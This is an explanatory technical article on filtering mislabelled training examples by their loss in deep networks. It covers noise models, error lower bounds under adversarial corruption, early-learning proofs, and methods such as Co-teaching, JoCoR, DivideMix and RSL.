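# Loss-based filtering of corrupted training labels in deep networks, and why it offers weak guarantees

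## Corrupted labels and what a guarantee can promise

Loss-based filtering is a way to train a neural network when some of the training labels are wrong. At intervals during training, it measures how badly the network fits each example, then drops the worst-fitting ones or gives them less weight. The method assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones.

Builders of large data sets often take labels from crowdworkers or web searches, and both sources introduce errors (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*). Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, report that 40.21% of labels are wrong in the worst human annotations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Attackers may also alter labels on purpose. A corrupted label is any training target that differs from the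 true one, through error or by design, and the corruption rate ε is the fraction of training examples whose labels are corrupted.

### How a network learns from labels

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output $f_\theta(x)$. To sort inputs into K classes, the network computes one raw score $z_i$ per class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

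$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Each training example pairs an input x with a label y. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the label. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, and for predicting a number it is often squared loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{sq}} = (y - f_\theta(x))^2$$

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. So if the network confidently classifies a photograph of a cat correctly, the loss is low under the label "cat" and very high under the label "truck".

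Training means adjusting θ to lower the average loss. The gradient of an example's loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of m examples, averages their gradients and takes a step of size γ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

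Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Corrupted labels do damage through the average gradient, because a mislabelled example contributes a gradient that pulls the parameters towards the wrong answer.

Large networks have enough parameters to fit every wrong label. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images uniformly random labels. Popular networks still reached zero training error, in about the time they needed for the correct labels. Fitting wrong labels one by one, with no general rule behind them, is called memorisation. Once a network has memorised all the wrong labels, its loss on them is low, so a filter can't use the loss to distinguish them from correct ones.

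### From random mistakes to chosen ones

The mildest kind of corruption is symmetric noise, which replaces the true label with another class chosen uniformly at random. With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a cat keeps the label "cat" with probability 0.8 and receives each of the nine wrong labels with probability about 0.02. Under pair-flip noise, all the errors in a class go to one other class, so every mislabelled cat might be labelled "dog". *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes pair-flip noise as harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

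Both are cases of class-dependent noise, which a transition matrix T describes completely. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. For three classes it might look like this:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

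Symmetric noise has 1 − ε everywhere on the diagonal and ε/(K − 1) everywhere else.

A single matrix gives every image of a cat the same error probabilities, but human labellers mislabel some images more often than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to receive wrong labels. With instance-dependent noise, the error probability varies with the individual input. For example, a sharp portrait of a cat might be mislabelled one time in a hundred, and a blurred one taken at dusk one time in three.

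Agnostic corruption, the most hostile kind, is limited only in its rate. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines it as corruption by an adversary who knows all the data and the learning algorithm, and who can change the labels of any ε fraction of the training examples to any valid values. If 500 of 50,000 training photographs show white cats, an adversary with a 1% rate could label all 500 "dog".

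The rate alone says little about how much harm to expect. In a two-class problem with symmetric noise, suppose a classification rule has true error R. It disagrees with the observed label either when the label is right and the rule wrong, or when the label is wrong and the rule right. The total is

$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(1-R) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)R$$

which rises with R as long as ε is below one half. The rule that fits the noisy labels best is therefore still the rule with the lowest true error, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains. The cost of the noise is more data. In the classical bound he presents, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², a factor of 25 at a rate of 40%. With ten classes the tolerance is greater still: Zhu and colleagues prove that symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged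 at any rate below 90%.

These results depend on whether the true label remains the most common one for each kind of input. Test results from *Co-teaching* (2018), an early paper on filtering by loss, are consistent with this. On a ten-class image task, ordinary training reached 94% accuracy under 20% symmetric noise, 66% under 50% symmetric noise and only 57% under 45% pair-flip noise. The pair-flip set had fewer wrong labels than the 50% symmetric set, but the true class led its rival by only 55 to 45, compared with 50 to about 6 against each rival under symmetric noise. The fall to 66% also shows a large gap between practice and the theory for symmetric noise, which concerns the best rule given unlimited data. A network with a finite training set can memorise wrong labels instead of learning that rule.

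Where noise overwhelms the true label, more data cannot help. For ten classes, Zhu and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an extra error below nine-tenths of the share of inputs where the noise may do this. They conjecture that this share is at most about 4% for the CIFAR-10 annotations with 40% wrong labels. If so, ordinary human error does far less harm than one would expect from its rate, and far less than an adversary who corrupted as many labels would do.

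### Four things a guarantee might promise

Defences against corrupted labels fall into two broad families. Methods in the first judge each example separately. Networks tend to fit regular, correctly labelled examples first, so these methods treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label and drop or down-weight those examples. Methods in the second family try to limit how far the corrupted examples can jointly move the average gradient, without identifying which labels are wrong. Researchers have proved guarantees for methods in both families, but the guarantees differ.

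Under a **ranking** guarantee, corrupted examples have a higher loss than clean ones. Gui and colleagues prove one for class-dependent noise, but only among examples that share an observed label. They assume that each diagonal entry of T exceeds every other entry in its row and column, and that the network is close to the one that would minimise the expected loss on the noisy data.

A **recovery** guarantee says that training finds the true parameters, or comes within a small distance of them. This makes sense when true parameters exist, as in linear regression, where the labels come from a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. Low error on new inputs then follows almost immediately. In a deep network, it is unclear which parameters to recover, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. Liu and colleagues observe that most earlier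 guarantees against agnostic corruption cover linear models or convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, and do not carry over to deep networks.

Under a **stationarity** guarantee, training reaches an approximate stationary point of the clean objective, which is the average loss the network would have if every training label were correct. At such a point, the gradient of the clean objective is small, so small changes to the parameters barely lower the loss.

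A **test-error** guarantee bounds the probability that the trained network misclassifies a new input, judged by the true label. Users of the network care about this probability.

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee low test error. The filter still needs a good estimate of ε to decide how many examples to remove, and the examples it keeps may be unrepresentative. In the white cat example, a perfect filter removes all 500 wrongly labeled examples and leaves no white cats in the training set. The remaining data do not determine how the network should classify a new white cat, even though every label is correct.

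Clean and complete data would not close the gap either. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained two copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with plain SGD. One copy started from random parameters. The other had first learned random labels on copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out. Both fitted 100% of the correct training labels, but the first scored 84.8% on test images and the second 56.0%. The researchers had deliberately built a bad starting point, and common training aids largely undid the harm. With randomly altered copies of the images and a penalty on large parameters, the scores were 94.7% and 94.2%. The experiment therefore shows that a bad starting point can do this harm, but not that it usually does. The result is still a concern for filtering, because a network that memorises wrong labels before the filter removes them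 has a similar history.

The same experiment is evidence against using stationarity as a proxy for test error, because both networks had nearly solved the clean objective. A small gradient can also occur where the training loss is high. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves this for small networks of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The theorem covers any finite data set whose two classes can be separated by a straight boundary, which is one of the easiest classification problems. For every such set, there are parameters at which all units output zero on at least half of the examples. Small changes to the parameters leave those outputs at zero, so these examples contribute no gradient. The network classifies the other examples correctly by a large enough margin that they also contribute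 no gradient under the loss used. The average gradient is therefore exactly zero, even though the average loss is above one half.

Liu, Sun and colleagues give a stationarity guarantee, but they acknowledge that they only "hypothesize" that a smaller clean gradient leads to better performance on new data.

### The floor under agnostic corruption

Under agnostic corruption, no method can guarantee a test error below a certain limit. Suppose two labelling rules, $f_0$ and $f_1$, agree everywhere except on a set D containing a 2ε share of all inputs, and D is split into two halves, A and B, each with a share of ε. The true rule could be $f_0$, with the adversary relabelling A according to $f_1$, or it could be $f_1$, with the adversary relabelling B according to $f_0$.

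| Inputs | Labels in the data if $f_0$ is true | Labels in the data if $f_1$ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Outside D | the shared label | the shared label |
| In A | $f_1$'s label (corrupted) | $f_1$'s label (true) |
| In B | $f_0$'s label (true) | $f_0$'s label (corrupted) |

The two columns contain the same labels. Each adversary has stayed within the budget of ε, and the learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it must produce the same classifier h in both. On any input in D the two rules give different answers, so h disagrees with at least one of them. Adding up over D gives

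$$\text{error}(h, f_0) + \text{error}(h, f_1) \ge 2\varepsilon$$

and at least one of the two errors is ε or more. If h answers at random, the same sum holds for its expected errors. In a finite sample the share of examples that land in A varies a little, so an adversary with a strict cap would choose slightly smaller halves, which changes nothing essential. More data does not help, and neither does a cleverer filter. At a corruption rate of 5%, no method can guarantee an error below 5%.

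The argument applies only when either rule could be true. An assumption that excludes one of them would settle which is true, and so would some trusted labels from D. Symmetric noise with two classes and a rate below one half would also settle it, because most labels in D would follow the true rule and the two worlds would produce different data.

Diochnos calls this technique the method of induced distributions, and he shows that an adversary can do much more damage when free to choose which examples to corrupt. If coin tosses decide which labels the adversary may change, and a finite set of candidate rules includes the true one, then picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels still reaches any desired accuracy at any corruption rate below one half. An adversary who chooses the examples can take a region holding slightly less than a 2ε share of the inputs and flip just over half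 the labels in each part of it. The majority label there is then wrong, and the best-fitting rule errs on the whole region, so its total error is close to 2ε.

For classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, 2ε is the general limit. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) restates the proof, which goes back to *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002). In the proof, D is a single input that makes up 2ε of the data. Whichever label is correct, the adversary makes half of the input's copies carry each label. A classifier that always gives one answer is therefore wrong on the full 2ε in one of the two cases. A classifier that picks each label with equal probability is wrong on only ε on average in either case.

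Blanc also proves that a randomised classifier can get arbitrarily close to the floor of ε when the adversary may change only labels. The algorithm repeatedly calls a procedure that returns the best-fitting rule in a given class. Diochnos shows that finding such a rule is NP-hard even for simple conjunctions of yes-or-no features, and SGD on a deep network has no general guarantee of finding it.

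## Why mislabelled examples tend to have higher loss

Filtering by loss works only while the loss on wrong labels exceeds the loss on right ones. Experiments published in 2016 and 2017 showed that this difference usually appears during training but doesn't last.

The random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). After fitting every random label, an Inception image network with 1.6 million parameters scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning of the training settings. The researchers also randomised each CIFAR-10 label with a set probability, which they varied from zero to one. The networks fitted the training set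 perfectly every time, while test error rose steadily with the probability, towards the 90% expected from guessing. Because the rise was gradual, the networks must have learned whatever regularity remained in the labels as well as memorising the rest.

Those results describe the end of training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order of events during training. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on the training set and on separate validation images. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

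Another experiment in the same paper helps to explain the order. The researchers trained a small network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, from 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels, the error rates varied much less between examples. The easy examples presumably follow simple patterns that many examples share. The hard ones show that a correctly labelled example can also have a high loss early in training, which is a problem for filtering.

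More recent measurements put numbers on the early period. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the following for simple fully connected networks after five epochs, averaged over ten runs:

| Corruption rate | Corrupted examples for which the network predicts the true label | Accuracy measured against the given labels |
|---|---|---|
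| 20% | 96.3% | 79.0% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 59.1% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 39.3% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 20.0% |

At that point the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epoch 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20. By epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

A network that predicts the true class of a mislabelled image gives the wrong label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. This doesn't guarantee that loss separates mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones, because with ten classes the network can classify a correctly labelled image correctly with a probability barely above 0.1, which gives a loss close to 2.3.

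### Shared and scattered gradients

The explanation starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Write **y** for the label as a list of K numbers, with a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere, and **p** for the network's list of class probabilities. The gradient of one example's loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J(x)^\top(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y})$$

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the K class scores with respect to the parameters. The label enters only through **p** − **y**, the loss-layer gradient. The factor J(x) depends on the image and the current parameters, so two similar images with different labels pull on much the same parameters.

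Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 photographs of cats, so alike that J(x) is almost the same for all of them. Symmetric noise at a rate of 40% leaves 60 with the label "cat" and gives each of the nine other labels to about 4.4 of them. At the start of training, the network assigns each class a probability of about 0.1. A gradient step moves the scores in the direction **y** − **p**, which sums over the 100 images to 60 − 10 = +50 for "cat" and 4.4 − 10 = −5.6 for every other class. The step therefore raises the "cat" score on all 100 images, including the 40 with wrong labels. For a cat labelled "truck", the probability of "truck" falls, so the loss rises.

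This shared push stops once the probabilities match the label frequencies, at 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 for each other class. A correct label then has a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51 and a wrong one has a loss of −log 0.044 = 3.11. To lower the loss further, the network has to fit the wrong labels individually, using details that distinguish one cat image from another, such as an odd background.

Mislabelled examples also produce a shared push when they all carry the same wrong label. Under pair-flip noise at the same rate, 40 of the cats are labelled "dog", and the initial push is +50 for "cat" and +30 for "dog". The push stops when the predicted probabilities reach 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The loss is then 0.51 for a correct label and only 0.92 for a wrong one, so most of the gap has disappeared.

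### Proofs of early learning

Several groups have proved versions of this picture, each for a simplified network and simplified data. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, assume that the inputs form tight clusters, each with a single true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least δ between classes. The network has one wide hidden layer with smooth units, and gradient descent minimises squared loss. If the share of corrupted labels in every cluster is at most δ/8, then with high probability the network predicts the true label for every training input after a limited number of steps.

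The cat example helps explain the form of that condition. Under squared loss, the shared push on a cluster's predictions stops when they reach the mean of its labels. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the mean moves by at most 2ρ, and the nearest class label is still the true one when 2ρ is below δ/2. The theorem allows only half that much corruption. With two classes at −1 and 1, the limit is 25% of the labels in each cluster, but with ten classes evenly spaced over the same range it is only 2.8%. Errors within a cluster need not be random, because the corrupted labels may take any of the class values. But the limit applies to every cluster, so an attacker who relabels all the white cats, as in the earlier example, would exceed it.

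Li and colleagues also prove that memorisation requires the weights to move far from their starting values. To give different labels to two nearly identical inputs, the network must turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output, and the smaller the input difference, the further the weights must move. A few early training steps don't move them that far. In a test on CIFAR-10 with early stopping, the losses of clean and corrupted examples were roughly separate at 30% random corruption and began to overlap at 50%. In simulated clusters, they were separate after 80 steps and overlapped after 4,500.

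Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that early learning occurs even in a linear classifier trained on two clouds of points. A fixed share of the labels is replaced by coin tosses, and there are slightly fewer dimensions than examples. At first the average gradient points roughly towards the correct boundary, because most points are correctly labelled. During this phase, **p** − **y** shrinks for correctly labelled points and grows for mislabelled ones. With two classes, the size of this term is one minus the probability of the given label, so the loss rises and falls with it. As the term grows for mislabelled points, they contribute a larger share of the gradient. They eventually dominate it, and the classifier memorises every wrong label.

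In both settings the input features are essentially fixed, whereas deep networks learn their own. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network that does learn features. Each input has two parts, a signal that depends on the true class and random noise that does not. Labels flip at random with a probability below one half. They prove that at some time $T_1$ the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. At that time, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2, so a single threshold separates them. Later the network memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

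This is the most direct theoretical support for filtering by loss in a neural network, but it rests on strong assumptions. The noise dimension must exceed a multiple of the square of the number of examples. With 50,000 training images, each image would need billions of numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Han and colleagues say that $T_1$ cannot be computed in practice and suggest using peak validation accuracy as a guide. In their test of a deeper network on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on the wrong labels did fall at first and then climb to 100%.

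### Exceptions to the usual order

Two studies from 2026 complicate this account. In one, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some of the answers replaced by random ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly earlier than the right ones under several optimisers, so a filter applied at that stage would tend to discard correct examples.

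Modular addition may be a special case. Pairs of numbers with the same sum have no obvious feature in common, so an early update that helps the network learn one pair does little to help with the others. But Liu and Lu found a similar early order on MNIST, where images of the same digit do look alike. In both cases they computed each step from the full training set instead of small random batches, and they suggest that wrong labels can then produce a stronger signal per example. Most practical training uses small batches, so the finding probably doesn't justify expecting the reverse order in general, but it does show that the order depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

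The other complication is that memorising random labels can do little harm. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the images were cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually worsened as the network memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test error after they had fitted every random label, and it barely worsened afterwards. The result was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that existing feature-learning theory for shallow networks predicts the opposite.

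If this holds widely, filtering has less damage to prevent in large networks. But in tests by Gui and colleagues, the test accuracy of a large network trained on CIFAR-10 with about 9% of labels wrong fell from 91.2% at its best epoch to 86.7% at its last.

### The losses of an ideal network

Gui and colleagues ask what losses a network would have if it minimised the expected cross-entropy over the whole noisy distribution, rather than following training step by step. They assume class-dependent noise and one true class for each input.

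An input of true class i carries label j with probability $T_{ij}$, so its expected loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} T_{ij}\log p_j$$

This sum is smallest when $p_j = T_{ij}$ for every j. The ideal network therefore outputs row i of the transition matrix for every input of class i, which is where the shared push stopped in the cat example. For an example labelled j, this network's loss is $-\log T_{jj}$ if the label is correct and $-\log T_{ij}$ if the true class is i. The correctly labelled example has the lower loss whenever $T_{jj} > T_{ij}$.

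That is their Theorem 1, the ranking guarantee described earlier. It requires T to be diagonally dominant in both its columns and its rows. The column condition gives the ranking, and the row condition ensures that the network's most probable class is the true one.

Theorem 2 extends the ranking to networks that are only close to the ideal. Suppose that every output probability lies within a distance d of its ideal value. In the worst case, the probability of the correct label falls to $T_{jj} - d$ and that of the wrong label rises to $T_{ij} + d$. The order survives if

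$$d < \tfrac{1}{2}\,(T_{jj}-T_{ij})$$

For ten classes with 40% symmetric noise, the network can be off by up to 0.28. This margin falls to 0.10 with 40% pair-flip noise and to 0.05 with 45% pair-flip noise.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 broadly agree with the theory. Gui and colleagues found that correct labels generally had lower losses than wrong ones under pair-flip noise at 30% and 40%. At 50% and 60%, where the condition on T fails, many wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones. Training on more of the data, which should bring a network closer to the ideal, widened the gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels. Meeting the condition on T is not enough to make the separation sharp in practice. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 53% to 61% between the losses of clean and wrong labels for a small classifier built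 on a fixed, pretrained image network.

The theorems also rank only examples that share an observed label. The following matrix satisfies the diagonal-dominance condition:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45&0\\0&0.95&0.05\\0.30&0.30&0.40\end{pmatrix}$$

Taking −log of each entry gives the ideal network's losses, with correct labels in bold:

| True class | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
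| 1 | **0.60** | 0.80 | never occurs |
| 2 | never occurs | **0.05** | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | **0.92** |

The correct label has the lowest loss within each column, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but a correct label in one column can have a higher loss than a wrong label in another. For example, a class-1 image with the wrong label 2 has a loss of 0.80, while a class-3 image with its correct label has a loss of 0.92. Lowering a single threshold for the whole data set therefore removes the correctly labelled image before the mislabelled one.

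Suppose there are 100 images of each class and the filter is given the exact number of correct labels, 190 out of 300. It keeps the 190 examples with the lowest loss, which are the 95 correctly labelled images of class 2, then the 55 correctly labelled images of class 1, and then 40 of the 45 class-1 images mislabelled as class 2. About 21% of the retained labels are wrong, and no image of class 3 remains. This failure comes entirely from comparing losses across labels, since the network is ideal and the filter has the exact corruption rate.

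In practice, losses also differ between classes. Gui and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, especially when label errors occurred between similar classes. Yue and Jha (2022), in *CTRL*, found it on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both groups therefore look for wrong labels within each labelled class separately.

### From the whole distribution to a finite training set

The ideal network minimises the loss over an unlimited supply of examples, in which images of cats appear with every label in the proportions given by T. A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. The loss on that photograph is lowest when the network gives its label a probability of one, whether the label is right or wrong. Minimising the average loss over the training set therefore pushes the network towards memorising the labels instead of predicting the rows of T.

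Yue and Jha tracked the loss on CIFAR-100 with 17% of labels wrong. The average loss on correct labels fell from the start, while the average loss on wrong labels stayed roughly constant for a long time before it also fell, as the network learned from every example. The averages were smooth, but individual examples' losses fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

Theorem 2 cannot apply to the later part of such a run. Under 40% symmetric noise with ten classes, the ideal network gives a particular wrong label a probability of 0.044. A network that has memorised the label might give it 0.99, a difference of 0.95, but the theorem requires a difference of at most 0.28. The loss on that wrong label is then 0.01, far below the ideal network's loss of 0.51 on a correct label. Gui and colleagues expect their condition to hold for only some of the training examples, even after a suitable warm-up period.

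## Selecting small-loss examples during training

The gap in loss between right and wrong labels opens early in training and closes as the network memorises, so a filter has to act while training is under way. At every step, small-loss selection trains the network only on the examples with the lowest current loss. *Co-teaching* contains the version that many later methods build on:

1. For the first few epochs, train on all or nearly all of the data, so that the network learns the patterns most labels follow.
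2. For each new batch, compute the loss of every example and rank the examples.
3. Keep the fraction R(t) with the lowest loss, where t is the number of completed epochs.
4. Average the gradients of the kept examples and take a step.

The keep rate falls on a fixed schedule:

$$R(t) = 1-\min\left(\frac{\tau t}{T_k},\ \tau\right)$$

Here τ is the fraction of examples the filter eventually drops, normally set to the corruption rate ε, and $T_k$ is the number of epochs over which the filter tightens. With 40% of labels wrong and $T_k$ = 10, the keep rate is 96% after one epoch, 80% after five and 60% from the tenth onwards. This gradual tightening serves as the warm-up. In the simple networks described earlier, memorisation began around epoch 10 to 12, so this filter would reach its full drop rate by about the time memorisation started.

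Consider one batch of 128 examples after the tenth epoch. The filter keeps 77 and drops 51. On average the batch contains 51 wrong labels, but the number varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 5.5. Even if every wrong label had a higher loss than every right one, the result would depend on the draw:

| Wrong labels in the batch | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
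| 46 | 77 right | 46 wrong, 5 right |
| 51 | 77 right | 51 wrong |
| 57 | 71 right, 6 wrong | 51 wrong |

On average, about 2.3 of the 77 labels kept in each batch are wrong, or 3%. Real rankings keep a larger share of wrong labels. When Gui and colleagues ran Co-teaching on CIFAR-10, 8% of the labels it selected were wrong under 50% symmetric noise and 19% under 40% pair-flip noise.

### Self-confirmation

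Training on a wrong label lowers its loss, so a mislabelled example that passes the filter once is more likely to pass again. This repetition matters because a few wrong labels per batch would do little harm if they were different each time. Suppose an image of a cat labelled "truck" gets through in an unusually noisy batch. The update raises the probability of "truck" for that image from 0.04 to 0.10, say, and the loss falls from about 3.2 to 2.3. In the next epoch the image is more likely to rank among the lowest 60% of its new batch. If it gets in again, its loss falls further, until it passes the filter as clean every time.

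Small-loss selection can drop unusual images even when their labels are correct. A photo of a cat from an odd angle starts with a high loss, so the filter excludes it from training. Its loss then falls only if the network learns something relevant from other images.

### Two networks: Co-teaching and JoCoR

Co-teaching trains two networks, f and g, from different random starting points. Both rank the same batch by loss. Network f then updates on the 77 examples with the lowest loss under g, and g updates on the 77 with the lowest loss under f. If f has begun to memorise the "truck" label on the cat, g probably hasn't, so g leaves the image out and f's update doesn't reinforce the error.

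The exchange slows self-confirmation but doesn't remove it, because f still selects the mislabelled cat for g. Once g has partly fitted the label too, it may select the image for f. *Co-teaching* argues that the second network weakens such errors, and compares the method with self-paced MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own low-loss examples. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching scored 72.6% and MentorNet 58.1% under 45% pair-flip noise. Under 50% symmetric noise, the scores were 74.0% and 71.1%.

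The benefit depends on the two networks making different mistakes. A follow-up method, Co-teaching+, therefore selected only from examples on which the networks disagreed. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, did the opposite. Their method, JoCoR, gives each example one joint loss:

$$\ell = (1-\lambda)\left[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\mathbf{p}^{(1)},y)+\ell_{\text{CE}}(\mathbf{p}^{(2)},y)\right]+\lambda\left[D(\mathbf{p}^{(1)}\|\mathbf{p}^{(2)})+D(\mathbf{p}^{(2)}\|\mathbf{p}^{(1)})\right]$$

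The vectors $\mathbf{p}^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{p}^{(2)}$ are the two networks' class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\mathbf{p}\|\mathbf{q})=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ is zero when the two predictions match. In each batch, JoCoR keeps the fraction $R(t)$ of examples with the lowest joint loss and updates both networks on them.

The agreement term doesn't depend on the label. If both networks predict "cat" for an image labelled "truck", the term is zero, and only the cross-entropy terms raise the example's loss. The agreement term's main effect is probably on memorisation. Networks with different initial weights tend to memorise a wrong label at different times, and the term penalises the network that memorises it first.

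Wei and colleagues ran an ablation experiment, which removes one component at a time, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, and the results fit this reading. Without the agreement term (λ = 0), test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, as it did for Co-teaching and for a single network with small-loss selection. With the term, accuracy on MNIST barely fell. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, JoCoR reached 79.4%, Co-teaching 71.3% and Co-teaching+ 57.1%. Co-teaching+ has little left to train on at high noise rates because very few examples have both a low loss and conflicting predictions.

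### Reusing the rejected images: DivideMix

A rejected image can still be used for training, even if its label is wrong. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards the suspect labels but continues to train on the images, using labels that the networks predict. It also does not use a fixed keep rate.

After a warm-up on all the data, each of two networks computes its loss on the whole training set once per epoch. The method fits a mixture of two bell curves to these losses, one for mostly right labels (curve 1, with the lower mean) and one for mostly wrong labels (curve 2). The probability that example i belongs to curve 1 is

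$$w_i=\frac{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\pi_2 N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

where N is the normal density and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the data assigned to each curve. Suppose 60% of the losses centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 40% centre on 3.1 with a standard deviation of 1. An example with a loss of 1.5 then has w = 0.59, and one with a loss of 1.7 has w = 0.31. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, DivideMix accepts the first label and discards the second.

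Each network then trains on the division made by the other:

- For an accepted example, the target is a blend of the label and the network's own prediction, $w\mathbf{y}+(1-w)\mathbf{p}$. With w = 0.6, the label "cat" and a prediction of 30% cat and 70% dog, the target is 72% cat and 28% dog.
- For a rejected example, the target is the average prediction of both networks over several randomly altered copies of the image.
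- The method sharpens both kinds of target towards their most probable class. It then trains on weighted averages of pairs of images, with their targets averaged in the same way.

The mixture model needs a loss distribution with two visible peaks, and asymmetric noise can remove them. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the network quickly became overconfident during warm-up, and most losses were close to zero. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore add a penalty on confident predictions during warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

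Their ablation also indicates how much the second network contributes. They compared one network from the jointly trained pair with a network that divided the data by its own losses. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network was more accurate by 0.2 points at 20% and 50% symmetric noise and by 1.2 points at 90%. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, the gap was 2.2 points. By this measure, self-confirmation lowers accuracy only slightly at moderate noise once a method also corrects labels and reuses rejected images. Co-teaching had a much larger advantage over MentorNet, but neither of those methods corrects labels or reuses rejected images.

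### Averaging losses over a whole run: RSL

Gui and colleagues avoid the feedback loop by selecting examples only once, after a full training run. Their method, RSL, first trains a network on all the labels and records every example's loss after each epoch. It averages each example's losses, ranks the examples within each labelled class and keeps those with the lowest averages. The network then trains on the selected examples.

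By the end of the first run the network has memorised many wrong labels, but an example's average loss over the run still reflects the early epochs. Suppose an example with a wrong label has a loss of 3.1 for 20 epochs and 0.01 for the next 180, while one with a correct label has losses of 0.5 and 0.01 over the same periods. Their final losses are identical, but their averages are 0.32 and 0.06. Averaging also smooths out large swings in loss between epochs.

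The theorem orders losses only among examples with the same label, so it supports ranking examples within each class. How much this helps in practice depends on the type of noise. Under 40% structured noise, in which labels move between similar classes such as cat and dog while other classes stay clean, ranking within classes raised the share of selected examples with correct labels from 92.0% to 95.0%. Under symmetric noise, the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

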